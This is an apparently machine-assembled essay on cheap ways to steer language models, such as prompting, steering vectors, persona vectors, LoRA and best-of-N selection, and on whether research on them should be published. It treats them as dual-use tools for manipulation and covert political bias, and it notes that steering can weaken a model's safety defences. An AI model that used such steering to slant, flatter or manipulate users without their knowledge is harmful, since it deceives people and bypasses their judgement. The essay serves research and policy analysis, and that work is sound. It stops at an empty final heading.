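# Cheap Steering of Language Models as a Dual-Use Technique for Persuasion and Manipulation

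## How language models are steered cheaply

Steering a language model means raising or lowering some attribute of its output, such as harmlessness, warmth, anger or partisan lean, without training a new model. Most of the methods come from research on making chatbots safe and understanding how they work. They are cheap, with some requiring only a paragraph of instructions and others a few hours on a single graphics card. They are not limited to benign attributes, so someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users, write propaganda or quietly favour one side of a dispute can try the same techniques. How much that person could achieve depends first on what each method does to the model and what kind of access it requires.

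### Inside a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds an adjustment to those numbers. These lists are the model's activations, and they differ with every text. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the lists. They stay the same until someone trains the model further.

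Companies that run a chatbot usually place a system prompt before the user's conversation. It contains instructions about role, tone and limits, and the user usually doesn't see it. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to its owner's computers and getting text back. An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen series, has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. People who run the model on their own machines can also read and overwrite its activations.

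### Persuasion, manipulation and covert bias

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often define manipulation by awareness instead, as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. A person can have sound material to reason with and still be unaware of how they are being influenced, as when a chatbot offers only accurate facts but picks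 them all to serve an undisclosed goal. A working definition of manipulation that covers both ideas is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, often without their knowledge.

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines a persuasion attempt as a model arguing for a position or giving one-sided arguments, whatever the user ends up thinking. Persuasive success, by contrast, is a measurable change in the user's belief. Researchers can count attempts by reading transcripts, but they need human participants to measure success.

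Covert bias is a consistent lean in tone, emphasis or helpfulness that is hard for a user to see in any single reply. Suppose a chatbot answers separate questions about two parties' tax plans. It gives four arguments for one plan, citing named experts, and two for the other, each introduced with "supporters claim". Every sentence may be true. The bias is visible only when someone compares the two answers, and few users ask both questions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists 38 such techniques in seven categories, including selection of information, framing, choice of authorities and double standards of evidence.

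Research or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, apply the term to all methods for aligning models with human values, which they describe as "purpose-agnostic tools". The same method that stops a model from giving out bomb-making instructions can make it withhold historical facts or political opinions.

### Prompting

The simplest way to steer a model is to give it instructions. Any user can type them into a chat box, and anyone who builds a product on top of a model can write the system prompt. Akbulut and colleagues steered their model through the system prompt. In one condition, the prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, it gave the model the covert goal without the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Both groups of participants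 talked to the same model with the same parameters, and only a few lines of hidden text differed between the conditions.

Users can steer a model with examples as well as instructions. In few-shot prompting, the user puts sample questions and answers before the real question to show the model the desired style instead of describing it. The effect can grow much stronger with dozens or hundreds of samples.

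Ball and Hackemann group system prompts with the filters that providers put around a running model. They rate these controls as easy to change, requiring access to the running system but little technical skill, and using negligible to moderate computing power. They call the controls' depth "superficial" because the effect disappears when the instructions are removed.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector acts directly on a model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called their version activation addition and built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran each prompt through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get the steering vector. Then, as the model processed an unrelated text,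 they multiplied the vector by a chosen number and added the result to the activations at that layer. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

They also made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank, and added it to GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose activations are lists of 1,600 numbers. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The method needed no training and no examples other than the word and the blank.

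One pair makes for a noisy direction, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore used hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter: one letter stands for the wanted behaviour, the other for its opposite. They recorded the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences over all pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In symbols, with h for the activations at the chosen layer:

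v = (average of h over the positive examples) − (average of h over the negative examples)

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A toy model whose activations hold only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Say the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative examples (1, 1). Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). If the model, in the middle of some new text, has the activations h = (2, 1), a strength of 0.5 gives

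h′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 1),

which is exactly the positive average. A strength of −0.5 gives (1, 1), the negative average. One vector thus serves to raise an attribute and to lower it, a fact that recurs in arguments about dual use.

The second number in the toy vector is zero because both sets of examples have the same value in that position. In a real model, averaging over many pairs likewise removes whatever the two sets share, but it keeps any accidental differences between the sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists common ones, such as length, syntax, overlapping words and answer format, and warns that the extracted direction may encode these artefacts instead of the intended concept.

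Anyone using a steering vector still has to choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also found that high strengths degrade the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this trade-off across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, combined them with 20 questions, recorded the activations at layer 15 and took the difference between the two averages. As they increased the strength, the wanted trait peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Only a minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting, gained from stronger steering. Averaged over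 all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompted replies from two models.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why the right steering strength is hard to find. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that it should behave in a certain way, for example as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for that belief, and a steering vector shifts the belief the model starts from. The two influences add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not), but equal steps in log-odds do not change the probability equally. A push of two units raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.2 to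 1.8 per cent, but the same push raises it from 12 to 50 per cent, and another raises it to 88 per cent. So a model can seem immune to steering and then change abruptly with a slight increase in strength. The account was fitted to yes-or-no questions about five personas, and its predictions of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real answers. The main results do not cover free-flowing text, which is a harder case.

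Combining a prompt with a steering vector can have a stronger effect than using either alone. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model gave the answer that accepts human correction with an average probability of 0.57. A suitable system prompt raised this to 0.79, the vector alone to 0.83, and both together to 0.93. The vector meant to increase sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, instead lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

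A steering vector on its own usually works less well than a prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two for personality, sentiment and language features in three models. Prompting worked better overall, and adding examples improved it further. Vectors could match or beat it when the target was broad, but fell well behind as the target became more specific. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, attribute part of the gap to the way a prompt changes the model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular vector methods do not reproduce. They trained small add-on models to imitate prompting by estimating a separate steering strength for each token. These beat existing activation methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, so the advantage of prompts may not last.

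The user of a steering vector can adjust its strength in small steps, and the vector puts no instructions in the conversation that a curious person could get the model to reveal. But steering this way requires access to the model's activations, so in practice the user must either have an open-weight model or be the company that runs a closed one.

### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of contrasting examples by hand is tedious and takes some skill. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this work, starting from only a plain-language description of a trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method, describes the original pipeline. A frontier model reads the description and writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions likely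 to bring out the trait, and a grading rubric. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and half to test it. The target model answers each question ten times under each prompt. A second language model grades the answers against the rubric, and the pipeline discards those that don't fit their prompt, such as an answer written under the "evil" prompt that doesn't read as evil. The pipeline then computes the vector by the usual subtraction, with activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer.

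With twenty questions in the building half, that comes to 1,000 answers for the trait and 1,000 against it before the judge removes any. The user writes none of them. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) tried several in a similar automated pipeline and found that larger ones brought only incremental improvements.

The recipe has spread quickly and scales up with little extra labour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to map 275 characters, from editor to jester, in three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per character, or 330,000 for each model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two smaller models, and found that the method works only if the model acts out the trait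 at least once on request. When safety training makes the model refuse, there are no positive examples to average.

Shortcuts also cause problems. Kocielnik and colleagues simplified the pipeline to five fixed templates, twelve fixed questions and one answer to each, with no judge. Some of their models answered that an AI has no free afternoons to spend, and those answers stayed in the average. Several questions were about deadlines and planning, so the text meant to express a taste for risk also expressed disorganisation.

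Their main experiment raises a doubt about vectors built from descriptions in general. They compared nine ways of constructing a "risk-taking" direction in four open-weight models. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person or a broad personality changed what the models reported about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how the models played two gambling-like games in none of 40, judged against random vectors. Steering can thus make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without changing how it plays. This gap is serious for an AI agent that manages someone's money. It probably matters less for persuasion, which the model carries out by talking.

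### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves. The user collects example prompts with the desired replies and trains the finished model on them a little longer, until its replies resemble the examples. Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which adjusts far fewer.

Most of a model's parameters sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

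W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and training adjusts only B and A.

The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, the two thin matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, about 1.6 per cent of that. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into such a small correction, and on the tasks they tried it was. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two could be enough. LoRA cut the memory needed to train that model from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

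The owner of that small file can merge the correction into the model, which then runs exactly as fast as before, and can later subtract it and add a different one. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up 354 gigabytes in this form, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Storage would be little obstacle to someone who wanted a differently slanted model for each of a hundred audiences.

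The training set can be small too. Chang and colleagues tested whether models start to persuade unasked. They took a published collection of 1,294 arguments on 56 everyday claims, removed the 280 deceptive ones, and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining roughly 1,000 at rank 32. The user needs access to the model's parameters or a provider that will train it on a customer's data. Unlike a system prompt, the change becomes part of the model, so every copy includes it. Ball and Hackemann call such changes persistent but note that further training can remove them.

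### Choosing among replies

Best-of-N sampling can also steer what users see without changing the model or its instructions. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies, y₁ to y_N, to a prompt x, scores each with a reward model, and shows the user only the reply with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, with higher numbers for preferable replies.

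Providers have long used reward models in training to teach a model what human raters like. Here the reward model only sorts finished replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also works with closed models, because it requires only their replies. The scorer doesn't have to measure quality. Bas and Novak had a language model grade replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed a given trait, and such a grader could also be used to choose replies.

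The effect of selection depends on what the model already produces. If one ordinary reply in ten has the wanted slant, the chance that at least one of N replies has it is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34 per cent for four replies, 81 per cent for sixteen and more than 99 per cent for sixty-four. The computation needed grows in proportion to N, while each extra reply adds less to that chance. If the model never produces the slant, selection cannot supply it. Selection also magnifies the scorer's mistakes, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that earns a high score through some flaw in the scoring. The advantage for a manipulator is that the unaltered model could have written every reply the user sees.

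### What steering costs

Prompting takes as long as writing the prompt, and best-of-N requires generating N replies instead of one. Researchers have reported running times for methods that change the model's internals.

| Work | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector, Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | one graphics card | under 5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | two L40 cards | 10 minutes |
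| Longest runs in a study with both steering vectors and LoRA, Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | one A40 card | up to 4 hours |
| Full search for one trait, Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | one H100 card | 9.6 hours |
| Full search for one trait, replies cut short, Zeng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | one H100 card | 3.0 hours |
| Full search for one trait, Zeng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | one H200 card | 12.6 hours |

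The long times in the lower rows come from the search for a good setting, not from the vector. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers and six strengths for each trait, and had a judge score replies from all thirty combinations. A user who wants one vector can stop at the first setting that works. Zeng and colleagues also tested a shortcut that predicts whether a trait is worth steering, using only grades of the unsteered model's replies to 20 to 40 questions. The predictions matched the full search for 92.5 per cent of the traits in one model and 88.5 per cent in the other, and required generating about a thirtieth as much text.

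All of these models are small by current standards, and larger models cost more to steer. These costs also exclude the largest expense, the original training, which the company that released the parameters has already paid for. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing needs of post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, as moderate to high. That is fair for a company that aligns a large model from scratch with human ratings, but it looks too high for someone who uses a thousand examples to adapt a downloaded model with seven billion parameters. Their other reason for worrying more about providers than about downstream users is more convincing. A provider who changes a system prompt reaches millions of people the same day, while the owner of a steered copy has to find an audience first.

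## Three views on publishing steering methods

A company that slants a chatbot for millions of users and a hobbyist who alters a downloaded copy can work from the same published papers. Researchers who develop steering methods therefore have to decide how much to release, and they disagree. Some would publish the methods and put controls on the people who use them. Others want someone to review risky work before it appears and hold part of it back. Defenders of free publication reply that openness makes models safer and that bad actors have other means. Most of these arguments concern alignment research, machine learning in general or the release of whole models, and some apply to steering better than others.

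### Publishing the methods and governing their users

Ball and Hackemann's view that alignment methods work whatever purpose they are used for rests on a common definition of AI alignment as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The definition does not specify whose intentions and values, so a government or company that can choose them benefits from every improvement in the methods. For example, a technique that makes a filter more accurate at recognising hate speech can also make it more accurate at recognising criticism of the government if it is given different training examples.

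Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They concede that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, so they limit themselves to two kinds of alignment that they think count as misuse under even the strictest definition. The first violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. The second serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. Under that wording, a company that announces its chatbot's political slant is less likely to be misusing alignment than one that hides it.

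They then compare building in such control at three stages: when filtering the text a model first learns from, during post-training, and while the finished model runs (inference time).

| | Pre-training filters | Post-training | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | original training pipeline | model weights | running system |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
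| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

Deeper changes to a model cost more. If a filter removes every mention of an event from the training text, the model cannot describe the event unless later training or the prompt supplies the facts, but few actors can afford to retrain a model for that purpose. Post-training is cheaper, and it has become easier to redirect now that some companies train models on written principles, because changing a principle takes less work than collecting new human ratings. Steering vectors are a form of inference-time control, but the access they require is closer to what post-training requires.

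Their remedies deal with the people who use the methods. They want providers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure laws don't help when the provider is abroad or the state itself is slanting the model, so they also call for standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that outsiders can run on a closed model. They want competition because no model will ever be fully neutral and users need alternatives, as newspaper readers do. They also want public awareness, and cite evidence that even short lessons can make people better at spotting misinformation. That evidence is less reassuring about covert bias, because every sentence in a biased answer may be true.

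Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research because poorly aligned models hurt people too. They cite reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and expect criminals and terrorists to benefit from models without safeguards. They also consider the libertarian argument that the research should stop because nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content, and because tricks for bypassing a model's restrictions may protect access to information under a repressive government. They still think abandoning safeguards would do more harm, especially as AI systems come to act with less supervision.

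They never argue for publication directly, but support for it follows from wanting the research to continue while directing controls at providers and states. The weakness of this position is that audits and competition can restrain a company with millions of customers, but not someone who runs a steered open-weight model at home and posts its output under false names.

Some steering researchers already withhold some details when they publish. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), a study of how steering can weaken a model's defences, acknowledges that releasing vectors that make models easier to attack could help people misuse those models. It reports only aggregate safety scores and leaves out examples of the model complying with harmful requests, but it still makes public that steering can have this effect.

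### Reviewing risky work before publication

The case for publishing less starts from the assumption, made by Hagendorff (2019) in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, that some people will always have malign motives and try to exploit whatever is technically possible. A researcher's good intentions then offer little protection. Hagendorff defines "forbidden knowledge" as knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, but he discusses only knowledge that would have dangerous consequences if made public. He would judge a case by how much harm could result and how soon, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse.

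One of Hagendorff's examples is social manipulation. Psychologists found that a few traces of someone's online behaviour are enough to predict personality traits, and political campaigners became interested in using such profiles for targeted persuasion. Hagendorff assumes that much harm, including "election rigging", could have been avoided if the scientists had kept their work private or never done it. But the effect he cites is that personalised adverts get more clicks, which does not show that they changed an election.

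Researchers can withhold part of their work or release it in stages. Hagendorff describes a scale of availability that runs from an idea through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and trained models to source code and a ready-made product. Each step reduces the skill needed to misuse the work. Reviewers or journal editors could ask for a delay, limit distribution to trusted recipients or, in the worst cases, reject the work. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter model in February, followed by two larger ones in May and August and the full version in November. The company reported "minimal evidence of misuse". Hagendorff doubts that its monitoring could have found much, since the company mainly watched online communities and could not see private plans.

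The scale works less well for steering. Reproducing a trained model takes money and time even when the paper is public, so withholding the model causes some delay. The formula for a steering vector is just a subtraction and an addition, so a paper that states it clearly gives a competent programmer most of what the code would provide, and withholding the code would achieve little. Reviewers could still withhold a finished vector, a set of training examples or a detailed recipe for hiding a political slant.

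Hagendorff also answers researchers who say that if they don't do something, someone else will. He replies that other groups might, but that leaps in research are not inevitable. He adds that moral behaviour spreads by example, so one group's restraint can encourage others. This reply is fair for difficult inventions, but weaker for methods so simple that several groups are likely to discover them independently.

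He thinks it makes no sense to restrict foundational research, because machine learning methods have countless uses, and that only very specific applied work could be a candidate for restriction. He also concedes that editors have no control over authors who post papers online themselves, and that companies may have no academic review process. He concludes that the limits should apply to how researchers share their findings and not to legitimate questions, although elsewhere he writes that researchers in certain areas have a duty not to do the work.

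In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) borrow the concept of dual-use research of concern from the life sciences, where it covers research that could reasonably be expected to yield something directly open to serious misuse. They consider the mere possibility of misuse too broad a test, since it would cover kitchen knives. They look for potential harm on a large scale, and adapt seven categories that American biosecurity advisers drew up for experiments on pathogens. In their version, making a pathogen more harmful becomes enabling models to write more persuasive disinformation, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing fact-checkers and other countermeasures, and making a population more susceptible becomes increasing its dependence on AI-generated text.

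Some of the parallels are loose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare a change in a pathogen's host range, which affects who can fall ill, to a fall in costs, which increases the number of possible attackers. They also conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole belongs in the category. If they are right, a reviewer cannot use the category to distinguish a paper on making chatbots polite from one on concealing propaganda.

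Grinbaum and Adomaitis want the label to raise awareness and spread responsibility among developers, providers and users. They recommend tests for deliberate abuse, independent attempts to break models, better training data and hidden watermarks that identify machine-written text. They do not recommend withholding papers. They warn that strict rules could damage open science and burden less established researchers most. They also acknowledge that biology's rules rely heavily on government funding, which the main AI developers don't need.

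More recent proposals specify more exactly who would decide. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) makes openness the default and sets out four levels of release: fully public, public with sensitive parts removed, shared only with vetted outsiders, and delayed. A committee, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, would decide on each restriction, and its members would have to put their names to the decision. They would describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider ways to reduce it, choose a level of release and set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. Omitting any of these steps would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record that something is being withheld, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee.

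This arrangement requires anyone who wants secrecy to justify it, which addresses the common complaint that laboratories use safety as an excuse. Navaie compares it to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects without revealing how to make the drug. That separation is hard to achieve in much steering research, because another team cannot check whether a vector works without knowing how to build it. Sharing the details only with vetted teams would allow some checking but shut out everyone else.

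In biology, researchers already withhold material in this way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of tests for how AI agents handle risky biological tasks, publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks and proposes letting approved researchers work with sensitive AI systems through monitored connections. Its example is biological risk, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders, and nobody has shown that steering is nearly as dangerous.

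Pre-publication review also appears in much more drastic plans. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes it among 28 ways governments could check compliance with an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The halt would mainly target research that makes frontier models more capable, so it might not cover steering. Scher also observes that around half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing power than eight high-end graphics cards provide, an amount too small for any known method to detect reliably. Building a steering vector can take one card and a few minutes. Review can therefore restrain hardly anyone except researchers who want to publish through recognised channels.

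Supporters of review can at least point out that voluntary caution is patchy. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, 31.8 per cent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. The sample was small and mostly from Europe and North America, and most of the 256 people who started the survey did not finish it.

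### Publishing freely

Defenders of openness argue that secrecy also harms people. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the benefits to society of letting anyone download a model's weights. Outsiders can investigate the model, scientists can repeat one another's experiments, and companies that build on it can compete. Much research on safety and on the inner workings of models is impossible without the weights. People who download them can also change how the model behaves, so a single company no longer decides for everyone what a chatbot may say. Steering methods are one way to make such changes, so defenders of openness see the ability to adjust a model's values as a benefit as well as a danger.

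Kapoor and colleagues don't deny that people misuse open models. They object to counting all of that misuse against the release. What matters is the marginal risk, the difference that the release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Releasing a model may make almost no difference if it tells people something they can find on Wikipedia. To estimate the difference, an analyst describes, in order, the threat and the likely attackers, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of what the release adds, how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to bioweapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the gaps leave these studies insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but do not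 make them wrong.

They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. In early 2024 they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement depended on the capabilities of the time. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Amateurs could use fine-tuned open models to produce images of particular people on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, and good defences were hard to find. Marginal-risk reasoning therefore does not justify publishing in every case. In the second example, people without special skills gained a new ability because they could cheaply adapt an existing model, and steering offers the same kind of adaptation for text.

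The argument concerns weights, but it extends to methods. The relevant measure is then counterfactual uplift, meaning what a misuser gains from a publication beyond what they could do without it. For steering vectors, the obvious comparison is with prompting, so a paper on vectors would give a misuser only the few abilities that prompting cannot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk may grow substantially over successive releases even if the marginal risk of each one looks acceptable. Suppose each of twenty publications raises some risk by 5 per cent over the level before it. Each might pass review, but together they multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has other limits, since it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

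It also needs measurements that hardly anyone has made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically make this comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise calls the counterfactual risk of open-weight models unclear. Defenders of openness can therefore say that nobody has demonstrated the harm, and critics can reply that nobody has ruled it out and that a release is irreversible.

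Another defence of publishing draws on experience with security software. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, at which more than 45 specialists examined how openness can improve safety. It quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a consensus among security experts that publishing tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because many attackers "will get their hands on tools whether or not they are open sourced". The paper also mentions that representation engineering, the family of methods that read and change a model's activations and that includes steering vectors, improved results on a standard test of truthfulness by 18 per cent.

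Hagendorff noticed a weakness in the comparison with software. Someone who discovers a security hole can wait to publish until the manufacturer has a patch, but there may be no patch for a method of manipulating people. Openness helps defenders most when they can use what they learn to fix the problem, which for a slanted chatbot would require detecting the slant and correcting it.

Kaffee and colleagues summarise objections that earlier work raised to legal restrictions on research: countries rarely agree on bans and cannot enforce them abroad, laws are imprecise and soon out of date, and interest groups can exploit them. Nobody can reliably predict which findings will be harmful.

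Ball and Hackemann also answer a further argument for publishing freely, that the danger is exaggerated. On this view, a state that wants to control what people learn from AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and does not need alignment techniques. In liberal democracies, constitutions and courts protect free speech, and European Union law prohibits some forms of manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that laws work only where governments are willing and able to enforce them, including on foreign models. Many countries have no such laws, and in the United States the constitutional right to free speech may even protect a private company that slants its model.

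The point about bans is stronger for censorship than for manipulation. People know when the government has blocked a chatbot, and some will look for a way around it. They get no such signal from a chatbot that remains available but leans slightly to one side, so a ban is a poor substitute for steering when a government or company wants to persuade people without their noticing.

### Where the views part

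Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who supports open research on principle will resist any restriction. But Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspect that most of it comes from differing beliefs about how the world works. People disagree about whether misuse is a greater risk than the concentration of power that secrecy can bring, whether withholding research would stop anyone, and how soon more dangerous systems will make publication rules necessary. For steering, these differences reduce to five questions.

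- **Does steering work equally well for good and bad ends?** Ball and Hackemann's warning assumes that it more or less does. If models take on a harmless manner easily but a consistent political slant only with difficulty, publishing the methods favours the people who make models safer.
- **Does a steered model change anyone's mind?** A method can alter every reply and leave readers' opinions where they were. In that case there would be little harm for reviewers to prevent, at least as far as persuasion is concerned.
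- **What does publication add?** The case for withholding needs misusers who would fail without the paper. If they can get the same result from a few lines of instructions, the loss to science buys nothing.
- **Can anyone detect covert bias?** Governing the users depends on this most of all, because auditors cannot act on a slant they cannot find, and customers will not leave a chatbot over one they cannot see. Defenders of free publication need detection too if outside scrutiny is to lead to repairs.
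- **Do the life-science rules fit?** Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens need laboratories, materials and usually funding, all of which give an overseer something to control. A person with a downloaded model and a graphics card needs much less, and the harm is harder to define than an infection.

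## Whether steering works as well for tone and character as for harmlessness

The claim that alignment methods can serve any purpose can be made exact for steering vectors. A vector is the difference between the averages for positive and negative examples, so swapping the labels only reverses its sign. Anyone who publishes a vector for honesty has therefore also published one for dishonesty. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a strength of +1 as typically inducing a behaviour and a strength of −1 as removing it.

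Adding a steering vector and subtracting it shift the model's activations equally far in opposite directions, but the text may not change equally, and the model may not still write sensibly after the reversal. Removing a trait also differs from producing its opposite, since a chatbot without warmth may be neutral rather than cruel. Only experiments can show whether the methods work as well for manipulation as for safety research.

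Anderson and colleagues tried a partial reversal by swapping the labels on some of their example pairs. If a share p of the pairs has the wrong labels, the expected vector is

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v,

so 20 per cent of wrong labels shortens the vector to 60 per cent of its length, and 40 per cent shortens it to a fifth. The experiments fitted this picture. The vector mostly kept its direction but lost length, and steering weakened noticeably once more than about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A user can make up for most of that by raising the strength. Examples of a different behaviour did more damage when mixed into the set, because they turned the vector towards that behaviour and gave the steered model a second trait. Someone who downloads a ready-made set of examples for politeness could get more than politeness.

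### A sign error in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accidental reversal of this kind. A language model was being trained to continue texts in a positive tone, with a reward for text that people would rate highly and a penalty for straying too far from natural language. A change to the code flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the model stayed fluent while it learned to write what people would rate lowest. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

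The accident shows that a model of what people dislike can also be used to produce it. But the accident is limited evidence about cheap steering, because it happened during full training with thousands of human ratings. The model also ended up producing whatever raters scored lowest, rather than the opposite of cheerful prose. In this case, that was a kind of content unrelated to the tone the researchers wanted.

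### Restoring honesty and compassion

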